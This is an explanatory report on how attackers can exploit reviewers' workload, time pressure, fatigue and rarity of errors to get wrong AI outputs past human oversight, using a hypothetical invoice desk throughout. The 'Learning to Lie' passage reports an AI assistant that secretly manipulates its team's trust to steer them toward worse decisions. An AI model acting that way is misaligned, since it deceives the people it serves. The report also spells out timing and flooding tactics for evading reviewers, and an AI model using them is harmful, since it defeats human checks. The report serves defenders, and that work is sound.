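# Attacks that exploit human workload and attention in AI-assisted decisions

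## How people check AI output, and how their attention can be exploited

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system recommends something and a person, the reviewer, can accept, change or reject the recommendation. For example, imaging software marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Fraud software scores a payment, and a clerk releases or holds it. Organisations employ reviewers partly to stop the AI's worst mistakes. That only works while the reviewer is paying attention, and attention runs short in ways that an outsider can predict and sometimes cause. Anyone securing such a process should therefore treat the reviewer's attention as part of the system, alongside the model and the database.

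### From input to final action

Most security research on AI looks at the model alone. A typical attack uses a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input that makes an AI system produce a wrong or uncertain output. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions a case in which one piece of black electrical tape on a speed limit sign made a self-driving car's vision system misread it. If the car acts on its own reading, the attack has already succeeded. If a person checks the reading first, the attack succeeds only if that person also fails to correct the error.

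Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe the steps in an AI-assisted decision. The model turns an input into a recommendation, and the person decides whether to rely on it or work out an answer independently. That choice depends on how the system has performed so far and on factors outside the system, such as the risk and urgency of the task and the person's confidence in their own judgement. Next, the person judges whether the output looks right. People who worked out their own answer can compare the two. People who didn't may still notice that something is wrong. For example, a driver who never looked at the stop sign will feel the car accelerate towards the junction. The process has four possible outcomes.

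| | The person leans on the system | The person works independently |
|---|---|---|
| The output looks right | It goes through, and nobody has worked the case | It goes through after a comparison |
| The output looks wrong | A fallback procedure takes over | The person's own answer replaces it |

A wrong output causes harm only in the top row, which is why Fan and colleagues describe attacks that fool the model as "only halfway successful". Each success or failure also changes how much the person relies on the system next time.

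The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers detect and stop. If an attacker fools the model with probability *p* and the catch rate is *c*, an attempt reaches the final decision with probability *p* × (1 − *c*). Suppose the attacker fools the model nine times in ten and reviewers catch two wrong outputs in three. Then 30% of attempts get through. The attacker can double that to 60% without fooling the model more often, by lowering the catch rate to one in three. The formula understates the risk because it uses an average catch rate, while an attacker can pick the cases and hours in which reviewers catch least.

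### Why a reviewer lets a wrong output through

Reliance means acting on the AI output, while trust is an attitude towards the system. A clerk who doesn't trust the software may still approve whatever it recommends because the queue is long. A colleague may admire the software but check every case because the rules require it. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) presents a statistical model in which trust is a hidden state that changes with experience and reliance is the visible choice that follows from it. Reliance is more useful to a defender because it is what lets a wrong output through, and an ordinary decision log records it, whereas someone has to ask people about their trust. More reliance isn't always worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which reports experiments with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses,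 links both very high and very low trust to inappropriate reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. Even a well-rested reviewer with an empty queue can show it, especially after a long run of correct outputs. Workload is a separate factor, the demand that tasks place on a person relative to the time and attention available, so it rises when cases get harder or more numerous, when a deadline moves closer, or when a colleague goes home. Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2023), in *DDoD*, split the mental load of a task into its inherent difficulty, the format of the information and the effort of processing it, and they point out that an attacker could interfere with any of these. Fatigue and time pressure can make a careful person check about as little as a complacent one.

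### An invoice desk

In a hypothetical accounts department, an AI system scores 600 supplier invoices an hour. It marks 540 as routine, which a person approves in batches, and sends the other 60 for individual checks. Two reviewers do these checks, which take 90 seconds each, so each reviewer can complete 40 an hour, or 80 between them.

Utilisation is the work arriving per hour divided by the work that reviewers can complete per hour. Here it is 60 divided by 80, or 75%, which leaves room for 20 more checks an hour. But this figure covers only a tenth of the invoices. A person who spent the whole hour on the other 540 would have under seven seconds for each. The desk's overall catch rate has to count wrong outputs on both routes, and a manager who measures it only on the individual checks will probably overestimate it.

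### What an attacker may want

The attacker's obvious aim is to get a wrong output accepted. At the invoice desk, the system would score a false invoice as sound and the department would pay it. The attacker may only need to control the text beside the recommendation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations that varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. People trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as correct answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations resembled expert communication, with authoritative evidence and a neutral tone, and people were most vulnerable on hard tasks. The main measure was participants' reported trust, so the study is weaker evidence about how often people would act on a wrong answer with real money at stake.

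*Learning to Lie* covers a related case in which the AI assistant itself is hostile. Teams of three people answered trivia questions with an assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant learned how their trust changed over time and used this to steer them towards worse decisions.

Other attackers may want to exhaust the reviewers. This can do harm even if every decision is correct, because it delays decisions and wastes people's time. Tag and colleagues give the example of an emergency loan programme after an environmental disaster. An attacker makes many applications look doubtful to the software, which sends them all to human staff, and people with urgent, valid claims wait for their money. At the invoice desk, the queue would keep growing while honest suppliers went unpaid. Tag and colleagues propose this as a threat to study. They did not test it on people, and they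 list how vulnerable human-AI teams are as an open question.

Other attacks aim to make people abandon a sound AI system. Lu and colleagues studied this with 225 online workers, who identified birds in photographs with help from a classifier that was right 96% of the time. Each person gave an answer, saw the classifier's, then gave a final answer. The experimenters tampered with 5 of the first 16 photographs. They left the last 10 alone, and the classifier was right on all of those. In the last 10 tasks, final answers matched the classifier's less often among participants who had seen it fail on photographs that people tend to feel sure about than among those who had seen it fail on randomly chosen photographs (p = 0.031). The effect was small, with the timing of the attacks explaining about 2% of the variation, and the difference in reported trust was less certain (p = 0.07). Every group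 saw some attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attack reduces reliance compared with no attack.

Losing trust in a machine can cause serious harm, even though it makes people think for themselves, because they may not have time to check everything. Suppose a handful of absurd warnings about well-known suppliers persuade the staff at the invoice desk that the scores are worthless, and they decide to check every invoice by hand. They now have 600 checks to do an hour but can do only 80, a utilisation of 750%. In practice they would have to pay most invoices unread or stop paying them, and either could benefit an attacker.

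The aims also conflict. An attacker who wants people to accept wrong outputs has to keep the errors inconspicuous, whereas one who wants people to abandon the system needs them to see it fail. Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that visible failures erode trust, and that people who stop relying on the model no longer pass on its mistakes. A defender who has prepared only for hidden errors may mistake a burst of obvious ones for a software fault and switch the system off, as the second attacker intended.

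### How an attacker gets past attention

An attacker can exploit reviewers' attention just by choosing a time when they are likely to check less carefully. The standard example, from outside AI, is a phishing email sent during a busy period, when the recipient is less likely to look at it closely. At the invoice desk, an attacker might submit a false invoice on the last afternoon of the quarter. Attackers can also choose a time when reviewers' trust in the system is high. Fan and colleagues (2025) simulate an attacker who times perturbations according to how much people currently rely on the system.

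An attacker who doesn't want to wait can create the workload. Many AI systems defer some cases to a person, usually because the system is uncertain. An attacker can trigger this with a perturbation that makes the system unsure, even if it doesn't cause a wrong answer. Tag and colleagues describe automated passport gates that suddenly refer large numbers of travellers to human officers, creating a backlog that draws staff away from other sensitive areas. The invoice desk has 20 spare checks an hour, and deferring fewer than 4% of the routine invoices would use them up.

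The third way is to hide in routine cases. A false invoice for a modest sum, similar to what a regular supplier sends every month, falls among the 540 and is approved with its batch. This doesn't require a tired reviewer or a mistake in the usual sense, because the process never assigned anyone to check that invoice. Fan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about low-risk tasks such as sorting email, where people often accept suggestions without scrutiny, so an attacker can make cruder changes and more of them.

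These attacks leave different traces. Extra workload increases the number of deferred cases, which defenders can detect if they monitor it. An attack that waits for a busy hour doesn't change the volume of work, so defenders have to compare the catch rate in busy and quiet hours. A wrong output among routine cases changes neither the queue nor the reviewers' behaviour, and it may go unnoticed until someone rechecks approved cases. Attackers can also combine these methods. Tag and colleagues note that overloaded reviewers become more susceptible to other attacks, so a flood of doubtful cases may be meant to hide the one that matters to the attacker.

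### How young the research is

There is little research to draw on. To measure how little, Fan and colleagues (2025) screened a list of papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The list had 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025, of which 5,719 had at least one human-related keyword in the title or abstract. They then used software to score how close each of these abstracts was in meaning to descriptions of six topics, including trust, decision-making and human-in-the-loop analysis, with a similarity cut-off of 0.4. After a manual check, they found that 9 papers engaged meaningfully with human topics, about one in a thousand of the original list.

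The method behind this figure is rough. The keywords include "behavior", "confidence" and "interaction", which are common in papers about models alone, and this is probably why more than 60% of the list passed. Nearly all the narrowing therefore happened at the similarity score and the manual check, and Fan and colleagues don't report how many papers each of those removed. They mention 15 keywords but list 14. Only 646 papers are from 2025, compared with 2,717 from 2024, which suggests they used an early snapshot of the list. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list kept growing until September 2025 and reached 13,697 entries across all years. It also covers only the preprint server arXiv, so it can miss work that psychologists and human-factors researchers publish in their own journals.

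Oddly, none of the 9 papers falls under decision-making or human-in-the-loop analysis, even though Fan and colleagues cite the bird experiment by Lu and colleagues, which is about both. The experiment was either filed under trust or missed during screening. The count is still good evidence that the field has neglected reviewers, but the exact figure is unreliable.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, a catalogue of attacks on human and machine thinking, also includes an entry called *Human Buffer Overflow*, which covers exploiting workload to make an attack more likely to succeed. Its example is a phishing email sent during a busy period. The entry lists the attack's maturity as "Theoretical", which the taxonomy defines as feasible but without a proof-of-concept test or a documented case in the wild. That rating deserves little weight either way because the entry's fields for real cases and references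 are empty, and the taxonomy's *CATv.2.0* page is labelled "draft".

Most of the direct evidence on these attacks comes from simulations and from experiments with volunteers who had little to lose. Defenders can use it to learn which weaknesses to look for, but not to estimate how often real attackers exploit them.

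## What makes people miss AI errors: workload, time pressure, fatigue and rarity

A reviewer may approve a wrong output because they noticed nothing wrong, or because they had a doubt but the queue was long and such doubts usually come to nothing. These two failures can produce the same catch rate but need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them before looking at how busy, hurried, tired or bored people review.

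### Two ways to miss an error

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separately measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily the reviewer accepts outputs. Some outputs look more wrong to the reviewer than others. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but an honest supplier's messy invoice can look worse than a carefully made false one. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between how bad wrong outputs look on average and how bad right ones look on average. The criterion is how bad an output has to look before the reviewer stops it, so a higher criterion means a greater readiness to accept.

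Two rates are enough to calculate both. *H* is the catch rate, and *F* is the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer stops. The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose the reviewers at the invoice desk check 1,000 invoices that the AI system has recommended paying, and 50 of these are false. Normally they catch 40 of the false ones and wrongly hold 95 of the 950 sound ones. Then they start catching only 30 of the false ones. The table lists three possible reasons.

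| | False invoices caught (of 50) | Sound invoices held (of 950) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal performance | 40 | 95 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reviewers are readier to accept | 30 | 29 | 2.12 | 0.81 |
| Reviewers are worse at telling false from sound | 30 | 232 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Reviewers approve one in four without looking | 30 | 71 | 1.69 | 0.59 |

If reviewers have become readier to accept invoices, a manager can lower their criterion for holding one again, for example by telling them how common false invoices really are or by no longer blaming them for holding a sound one. Catching 40 false invoices again would mean holding 66 more sound ones, which may be an acceptable trade-off.

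If reviewers had become worse at telling false invoices from sound ones, the same push would make them hold far too many sound ones. To catch 40 false invoices with a d′ of 0.95, they would have to hold about 435 of the 950 sound ones. Reviewers in this position need more time, fewer other jobs or better information about each invoice.

Reviewers who approve a quarter of the invoices unread still judge the rest as well as ever. They need shorter stints or a smaller queue, and urging them to try harder probably won't help for long. Their figures fall between those of the other two groups, so a manager could easily mistake the skipped reading for a change in attitude. The time reviewers spend on each invoice can also help tell the two apart.

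These calculations assume that the impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, which real ones may not. They also require the false alarm rate, so someone has to follow up on the held invoices and count those that were fine.

### Workload

Aviation researchers call it automation complacency when people stop monitoring an automatic system properly. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an early experiment in which 40 people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did the steering and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant in some conditions, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant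 routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied.

The usual explanation is that people attend to the work that can't proceed without them. Steering gets worse at once if neglected, whereas the automated job appears to run without help. In their review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey similarly concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People did well when they had only one task, so they were evidently able to spot the failures. With more to do, they seem to have missed failures because they weren't checking, like someone approving items unread, rather than because their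 judgement was poor.

A trial in which reviewers do nothing except review will probably overstate their catch rate if on a normal day they also answer the phone, train a new colleague and deal with complaints. The defender should measure the rate while they do those other jobs. Less reliable systems are also a concern, because the constant condition included a system whose reliability was consistently low. People seem to settle into a way of treating any system that behaves predictably.

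Removing the other tasks doesn't guarantee careful checking, though. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that researchers have also found automation bias in people with a single task, and that the difficulty of verifying the output may be partly responsible. If confirming a recommendation takes ten minutes and accepting it takes one second, a reviewer with no other work may still accept it without checking.

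The flight experiment also differs from an AI-assisted decision because its participants had no recommendation to accept or reject. They made omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, rather than commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Missing a false invoice in the routine batch is also an omission error, so the 1993 result applies fairly directly there. It is weaker evidence about a doctor who agrees with an AI diagnosis.

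### Time pressure

Fan and colleagues (2025) cite mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. They write that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI and may skip verification even when the stakes are high, which an attacker can exploit. This claim comes from earlier research, since their own test of timing is a simulation. They also cite research in which people who had longer to decide, and so had time to verify the AI's suggestions, accepted more of them.

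Anchoring is one reason to expect time pressure to make people miss more AI errors. People who see a number or an answer first tend to start from it and adjust, and they stop adjusting sooner when they are rushed. If the AI's answer comes first, a hurried person's final answer should be closer to it.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the effect of time pressure with logic puzzles in which online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. The screen showed all the information they needed. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined overreliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

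In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers. Among those who saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, overreliance was 0.41 without timers and 0.59 with them (p = 0.008), which means the catch rate fell from 59% to 41%. That is a large change for such mild pressure. The timer turned red after 60 seconds but kept counting, and participants could ignore it. However, the comparison probably included about 45 people in each group, and half of the AI's "errors" were second-best answers that a hurried person might reasonably take.

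The overall scores would not have alerted a manager. Timers lowered accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.74 for participants with the AI's advice, compared with 0.66 to 0.51 for those with no AI. Relying on the AI was therefore a sensible way to cope with the timers, as long as its errors were random. But an attacker who chooses which outputs are wrong can exploit the fact that people catch fewer errors under time pressure, and a few successful attacks would hardly affect average accuracy.

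The smaller experiment, by contrast, found no statistically significant effect of timers on overreliance on advice shown at the start. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and overreliance was 0.56 with timers and 0.51 without (p = 0.13). One likely reason is that people who had worked against the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. If reviewers in real jobs do the same, the hour after a rush could be nearly as risky as the rush itself, and a defender who compares busy hours with quiet ones will underestimate the effect of the rush. The experiment covered only minutes, so whether the habit lasts for an hour still needs to be checked.

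It also matters whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. In the larger experiment, overreliance among participants who had to answer first was 0.36 without timers and 0.44 with them, a smaller rise than among those who saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and colleagues in which everyone answered first. Giving people less time to study the problem didn't consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to revise their answer usually reduced it.

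Hurried people may take the most readily available answer. That would be the AI's recommendation if it is already on the screen, or their own answer if they have already committed to one. This explanation fits all of these results, although none of the experiments set out to test it. Deadlines therefore don't always increase reliance on the AI, but it is reasonable to assume that they do in the many systems that show the recommendation first.

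Relying more on automation can also improve decisions. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller of people who had a highly reliable aid. When they had enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid alone would have. Under time pressure, they tended to follow its recommendations and did as well as the aid or better. Slowing reviewers down may therefore protect an organisation against planned attacks but make its decisions on ordinary cases less accurate.

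### What happened with trained pathologists

Logic puzzles are a poor guide to how professionals use AI advice, because professionals can check it against years of knowledge. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates after a two-week break. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images. The AI was a working detection model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

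In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates of tumour cell proportion, an expert who had originally been right ended up wrong after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the proportion that one form of genetic test needs. Under time limits, the errors from these reversals were larger and the experts relied more on the AI overall. A hospital that counted only the reversals would have missed this harm, because they did not become more frequent.

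The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the score is 0.5. If the true figure was 20%, this compromise puts the tissue on the wrong side of the threshold. Experts in the study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one, so near a threshold, an attacker might only need to move an expert's estimate part of the way towards the AI's.

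The 7% figure is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong AI estimates that misled an expert must have been higher. But specialists often disagree with one another about tumour percentages, and no one repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may be experts giving a slightly different answer two weeks later. The figure also leaves out experts who were wrong from the start and whose error the AI then confirmed. An earlier study by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), deals with this kind of false confirmation.

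Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an approval is poor evidence that they checked it. Still, the AI improved the experts' overall performance and reduced the harm done by the time limits.

### Time on task and fatigue

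The vigilance decrement is the tendency for people to detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor for them. In the traditional laboratory task, someone watches or listens for a brief signal among many ordinary ones and cannot go back to a signal they missed. Likely causes of the decrement include boredom and the effort of staying ready for something that rarely happens.

In much of the review of AI outputs, the item stays in front of the reviewer until they move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this point about images in medical screening, and it also holds for invoices. A reviewer whose mind drifts for five seconds can look again, which isn't possible with a live camera feed. The classic findings therefore apply most directly to people who supervise a continuous process, and defenders should be more cautious about applying them to people working through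 a queue.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring automation began to miss failures after about 20 minutes when the automation performed steadily and they had other work to do. People with no other task detected failures well, so the lapses may not have been a vigilance decrement, which is a decline in attention caused by time spent monitoring. Frequent breaks might therefore do little for a reviewer in that position, and giving the other work to someone else might help more.

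Tiredness from lost sleep is a separate problem. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey noted in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* that researchers knew something about how a decision aid's reliability affects performance but little about how the user's state does. Tired people might accept more of the aid's advice, or they might distrust themselves and check more slowly, in which case they would catch as many errors but the queue would grow. An organisation with night shifts should compare its day and night figures before assuming either.

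### Rarity

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of half. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, who look for very rare targets. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

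As an AI system becomes more accurate, fewer ordinary errors reach reviewers, but reviewers also stop expecting errors, which helps an attacker who supplies a wrong output. If the search results carried over exactly to AI-assisted decisions, the attacker's output would get past the reviewer more than four times as often. They won't carry over exactly, but the direction is plausible, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of wrong outputs when a vendor improves its system's accuracy.

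Most researchers explain the effect by a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they say a target is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches where targets appeared on 1–30% of trials and searches where they appeared on 40–60%. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other things, differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

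The size of the effect is less certain than that narrow interval suggests. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Results also differ between experiments. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, rarity affected both sensitivity and criterion, but it explained far more of the variation in criterion.

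Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a rival explanation. They had 60 people look for a T among L shapes 1,420 times, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. On trials with a target, leaving mind wandering out of the statistical model made the fit far worse, but leaving out rarity did not make it any worse.

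If that is right, many low-prevalence misses belong in the "without looking" row of the invoice table, and telling reviewers to be stricter won't fix them. But mind wandering was self-reported, and people who sensed they had rushed an answer may have been more likely to report that their minds had wandered. Each person in the rare-target group also had only about 35 trials in which a target appeared and the question about mind wandering followed. Mind wandering made people slower to say that nothing was there, yet people in the rare-target group were faster to say it. Something else must have hurried them, such as a lower expectation of finding anything or the habit of pressing the same key, as when people dismiss a long series of approval prompts. Mind wandering and this hurrying probably each explain some of the misses.

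### Why rarity may matter less in some jobs

Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Many reviewers get no such feedback. A clerk may not learn whether an approved invoice was false until months later, if ever. Laboratory studies with constant feedback could therefore overstate how much rarity affects these reviewers.

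Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they began to count more things as belonging to a category when true examples became scarce. A reviewer who rarely sees a false invoice might similarly start to suspect ordinary ones. Studies closer to real work mostly show weaker effects. When novices and experts identified cancerous blood cells without feedback, rarity did not significantly raise or lower their threshold for calling a cell cancerous.

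Still, a lack of feedback does not prevent the effect by itself, because the letter-search participants received none and missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Whether the effect occurs in a given review team depends on whether the work is more like searching a crowded picture or classifying one item at a time, and on what feedback reviewers get afterwards. A defender can test for it safely by inserting planted errors, which are outputs known to be wrong, at more than one frequency and comparing the catch rates.

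Remedies have been hard to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including putting two searchers on the same task and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect more of the rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. This pattern is consistent with the bursts lowering the criterion without changing sensitivity. The invoice desk should therefore plan for extra held invoices before it adopts anything similar.

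### What a defender can infer

No one in these experiments was trying to get an error past the participants. The AI's mistakes came at random, from a programmed schedule or from the natural weaknesses of a real model. The studies therefore show when people miss errors, but not what happens when an attacker picks the moment. It is reasonable to infer that picking the moment would help an attacker, but the size of the advantage is unknown and depends on how well an outsider can observe the reviewers' workload.

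The evidence suggests that these effects overlap, so defenders shouldn't add or multiply the published figures to estimate the combined risk when, for example, the last afternoon of a quarter brings a long queue, a deadline, tired staff and rare errors. When Swaroop and colleagues showed AI advice on only some of the puzzles, people relied on it more than when they always saw it, but only in the group without timers. Timers had already raised reliance, and irregular advice didn't raise it further. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable evidence that time limits increased the effect of rarity on the criterion.

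Who reviews a case may matter as much as when they review it. In both alien experiments, participants who relied too much on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second, and brief personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict who would. Ten reviewers who catch 60% of errors on average could all perform similarly, or some could be careful while others approve nearly everything. If they vary that much, an attacker who can influence which reviewer gets a case, or who submits it several times, will succeed much more often than the average suggests. Assigning cases at random prevents attackers from choosing a reviewer, and limiting resubmissions makes repeated attempts harder.

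The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates for any particular organisation, but the conditions behind them are a good guide to where it should take its own measurements. At the invoice desk, that means recording wrongly held invoices as well as catches, and separating the results by reviewer, hour and other work under way, including in the hour after a rush. If the catch rate and the number of wrongly held invoices both fall at quarter end, the reviewers have become more willing to accept invoices, and clearer instructions may be enough. If the catch rate falls but wrongly held invoices rise, the reviewers can no longer tell good invoices from bad at that pace, and the department needs more people or fewer invoices.

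## Finding the routine decisions that pass without scrutiny

An organisation can only measure a catch rate for decisions it knows people are making. Often, accepting an AI output doesn't feel like a decision. Someone approves a batch, leaves a suggested category unchanged, or sends a form with fields the software filled in. An attacker will probably prefer these decisions to a case that two managers have to sign, so a defender should start by listing them.

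### Making the list

*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, borrows four questions for analysing threats: what are you working on, what can go wrong, what will you do about it, and did you do it well enough? An inventory of decisions answers the first question and supplies most of the facts needed to answer the second.

It is better to start from actions than from AI products, because staff may not think of some of their software as AI.

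1. List everything the process does that has an effect, such as sending a payment, changing a record or closing an alert.
2. For each action, work backwards to the last person who could have stopped it, and ask whether they had an AI output in front of them.
3. Add the approvals that need no click. These include rules that approve a case if nobody objects by Friday, and boxes that tell the software not to ask again. One human decision then covers many later outputs.
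4. Compare the list with the decision log and with what staff actually do, since a written procedure may describe checks that nobody has time for.

The next step is to record the same six facts about each decision. The entries below are for the hypothetical invoice desk, with one added decision its manager might easily forget.

| | Routine batch | Individual check | Change of a supplier's bank details |
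|---|---|---|---|
| Who can influence the input | Anyone who can send an invoice | Anyone who can send an invoice | Anyone who can pass as a supplier by email |
| Volume | 540 an hour | 60 an hour | A few a day |
| Risk label and its source | Routine, from the AI system | Doubtful, from the AI system | Routine, from a rule for office paperwork |
| What an outsider can observe | Payment arrives the same day | Payment takes longer, and staff may ring with questions | A confirmation arrives within minutes |
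| Review time | Almost none | 90 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Can the desk undo it? | Only if someone notices before the money moves on | Only if someone notices before the money moves on | Yes, but not the payments already sent |

Review times should come from the log, and the average isn't enough, because a reviewer who averages 90 seconds might spend 175 seconds on half the cases and five on the rest. Reversibility also depends on when someone next looks at the action. If the desk has a week to undo it but nobody looks at it again for a month, it is permanent in practice.

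In their analysis of attack timing, Fan and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows exactly how people decide whether to rely on the AI. A real outsider has to work this out from clues, such as which invoices the desk pays quickly, and organisations seldom think about what outsiders can observe. Fan and colleagues suggest watching for signs that someone is probing the process and making reviewers' behaviour less predictable. For a self-driving car, they propose comparing the map with the camera at random moments, so that an attacker can't tell when a tampered sign will go unchecked.

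### What each decision could cost

The inventory gives a defender most of what they need for a rough estimate:

expected loss = attempts × chance the AI errs × chance the error is accepted × loss per case

Suppose the AI passes every false invoice. An attacker gets fifty false invoices for €400 each into the routine batch, where nobody checks them. The expected loss is 50 × 1 × 1 × €400, or €20,000. Another attacker sends one false invoice for €15,000, and it goes to a reviewer who catches 80% of false invoices. The expected loss is 1 × 1 × 0.2 × €15,000, or €3,000.

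The small invoices cost almost seven times as much, even though managers worry about invoices like the large one. The small ones are also hard to find by chance. If the desk works eight hours a day for 20 days a month, it approves 86,400 routine invoices, and fifty false ones would be about one in 1,700.

This comparison depends heavily on the number of attempts, the figure a defender is least likely to know. Each false invoice costs the desk €400 in the batch and an average of €3,000 in the individual checks, so it takes eight in the batch to cost more than one in the individual checks. Reviewers catch four in five false invoices on the individual route. If the department blocks a sender after the first catch, an attacker gets an average of only a quarter of an invoice through first, and the expected loss can't exceed €3,750 however many they planned to send. Without the block, seven attempts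 would have an expected loss of €21,000. Nobody catches false invoices in the batch, so the block would never stop an attacker there.

An expected loss is also an average. The €15,000 invoice costs the full amount one time in five and nothing the rest of the time. A small charity that couldn't survive losing €15,000 should record the worst case as well. The loss per case should include harm to others, such as a supplier who goes unpaid because the money went elsewhere.

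### Do people check less when less is at stake?

Fan and colleagues predict that attackers can use larger and more frequent perturbations in low-risk tasks. Mistakes that nobody notices don't reduce people's reliance on the AI, so the attacker can continue. In slow, high-risk work such as financial approval, Fan and colleagues expect people to check more carefully. An attacker there would need subtler changes and might lose all influence once someone spotted one.

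This fits the invoice desk well, but Fan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how risk affects reliance. They cite research in which the same decision-makers became more willing to use AI when errors were costly. Yet in their mathematical model, higher risk makes people rely on the AI less. The part of the reliance score that depends on risk is

*K* = *w* × e^(−*k*)

where *k* is the risk of the task and *w* is the weight given to risk. Raising *k* from 0 to 1 cuts this part of the score by 63%, and raising it to 2 cuts it by 86%. Fan and colleagues chose the curve to represent a rapid fall in trust and did not fit it to data.

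They don't test the prediction in their analysis of attack timing either. There they set the risk term to zero and assume that each attack lowers the person's opinion of the AI, which rules out tasks where nobody notices the attack. Their support for closer checking in high-risk work is also thin, since one of the two works they cite for it is the earlier study by Rosbach's group, which is about false confirmation and time pressure.

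Both accounts could be true. Someone about to approve a large payment may be more eager to see the AI's recommendation and also more eager to check it. The catch rate depends on how often people accept the AI's wrong outputs, not on how willing they are to use it. To find out whether higher stakes make people accept more or fewer errors, an experiment would have to vary the stakes, keep the errors equally hard to spot, and count how many people accept them. An organisation can test this on its own staff by planting similar errors in small and large cases.

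At the invoice desk, the ranking stays the same whether high stakes make reviewers follow the AI more or less often. Even if they followed it every time, the single large invoice would cost €15,000, which is still less than €20,000. But a defender shouldn't assume a high catch rate for a decision just because it is important.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, and many ask a person for permission as they work. These permission prompts belong in the inventory. A developer may see hundreds in a day and can answer each by pressing one key. Most are about harmless commands, but occasionally one is about a command that could wipe a database.

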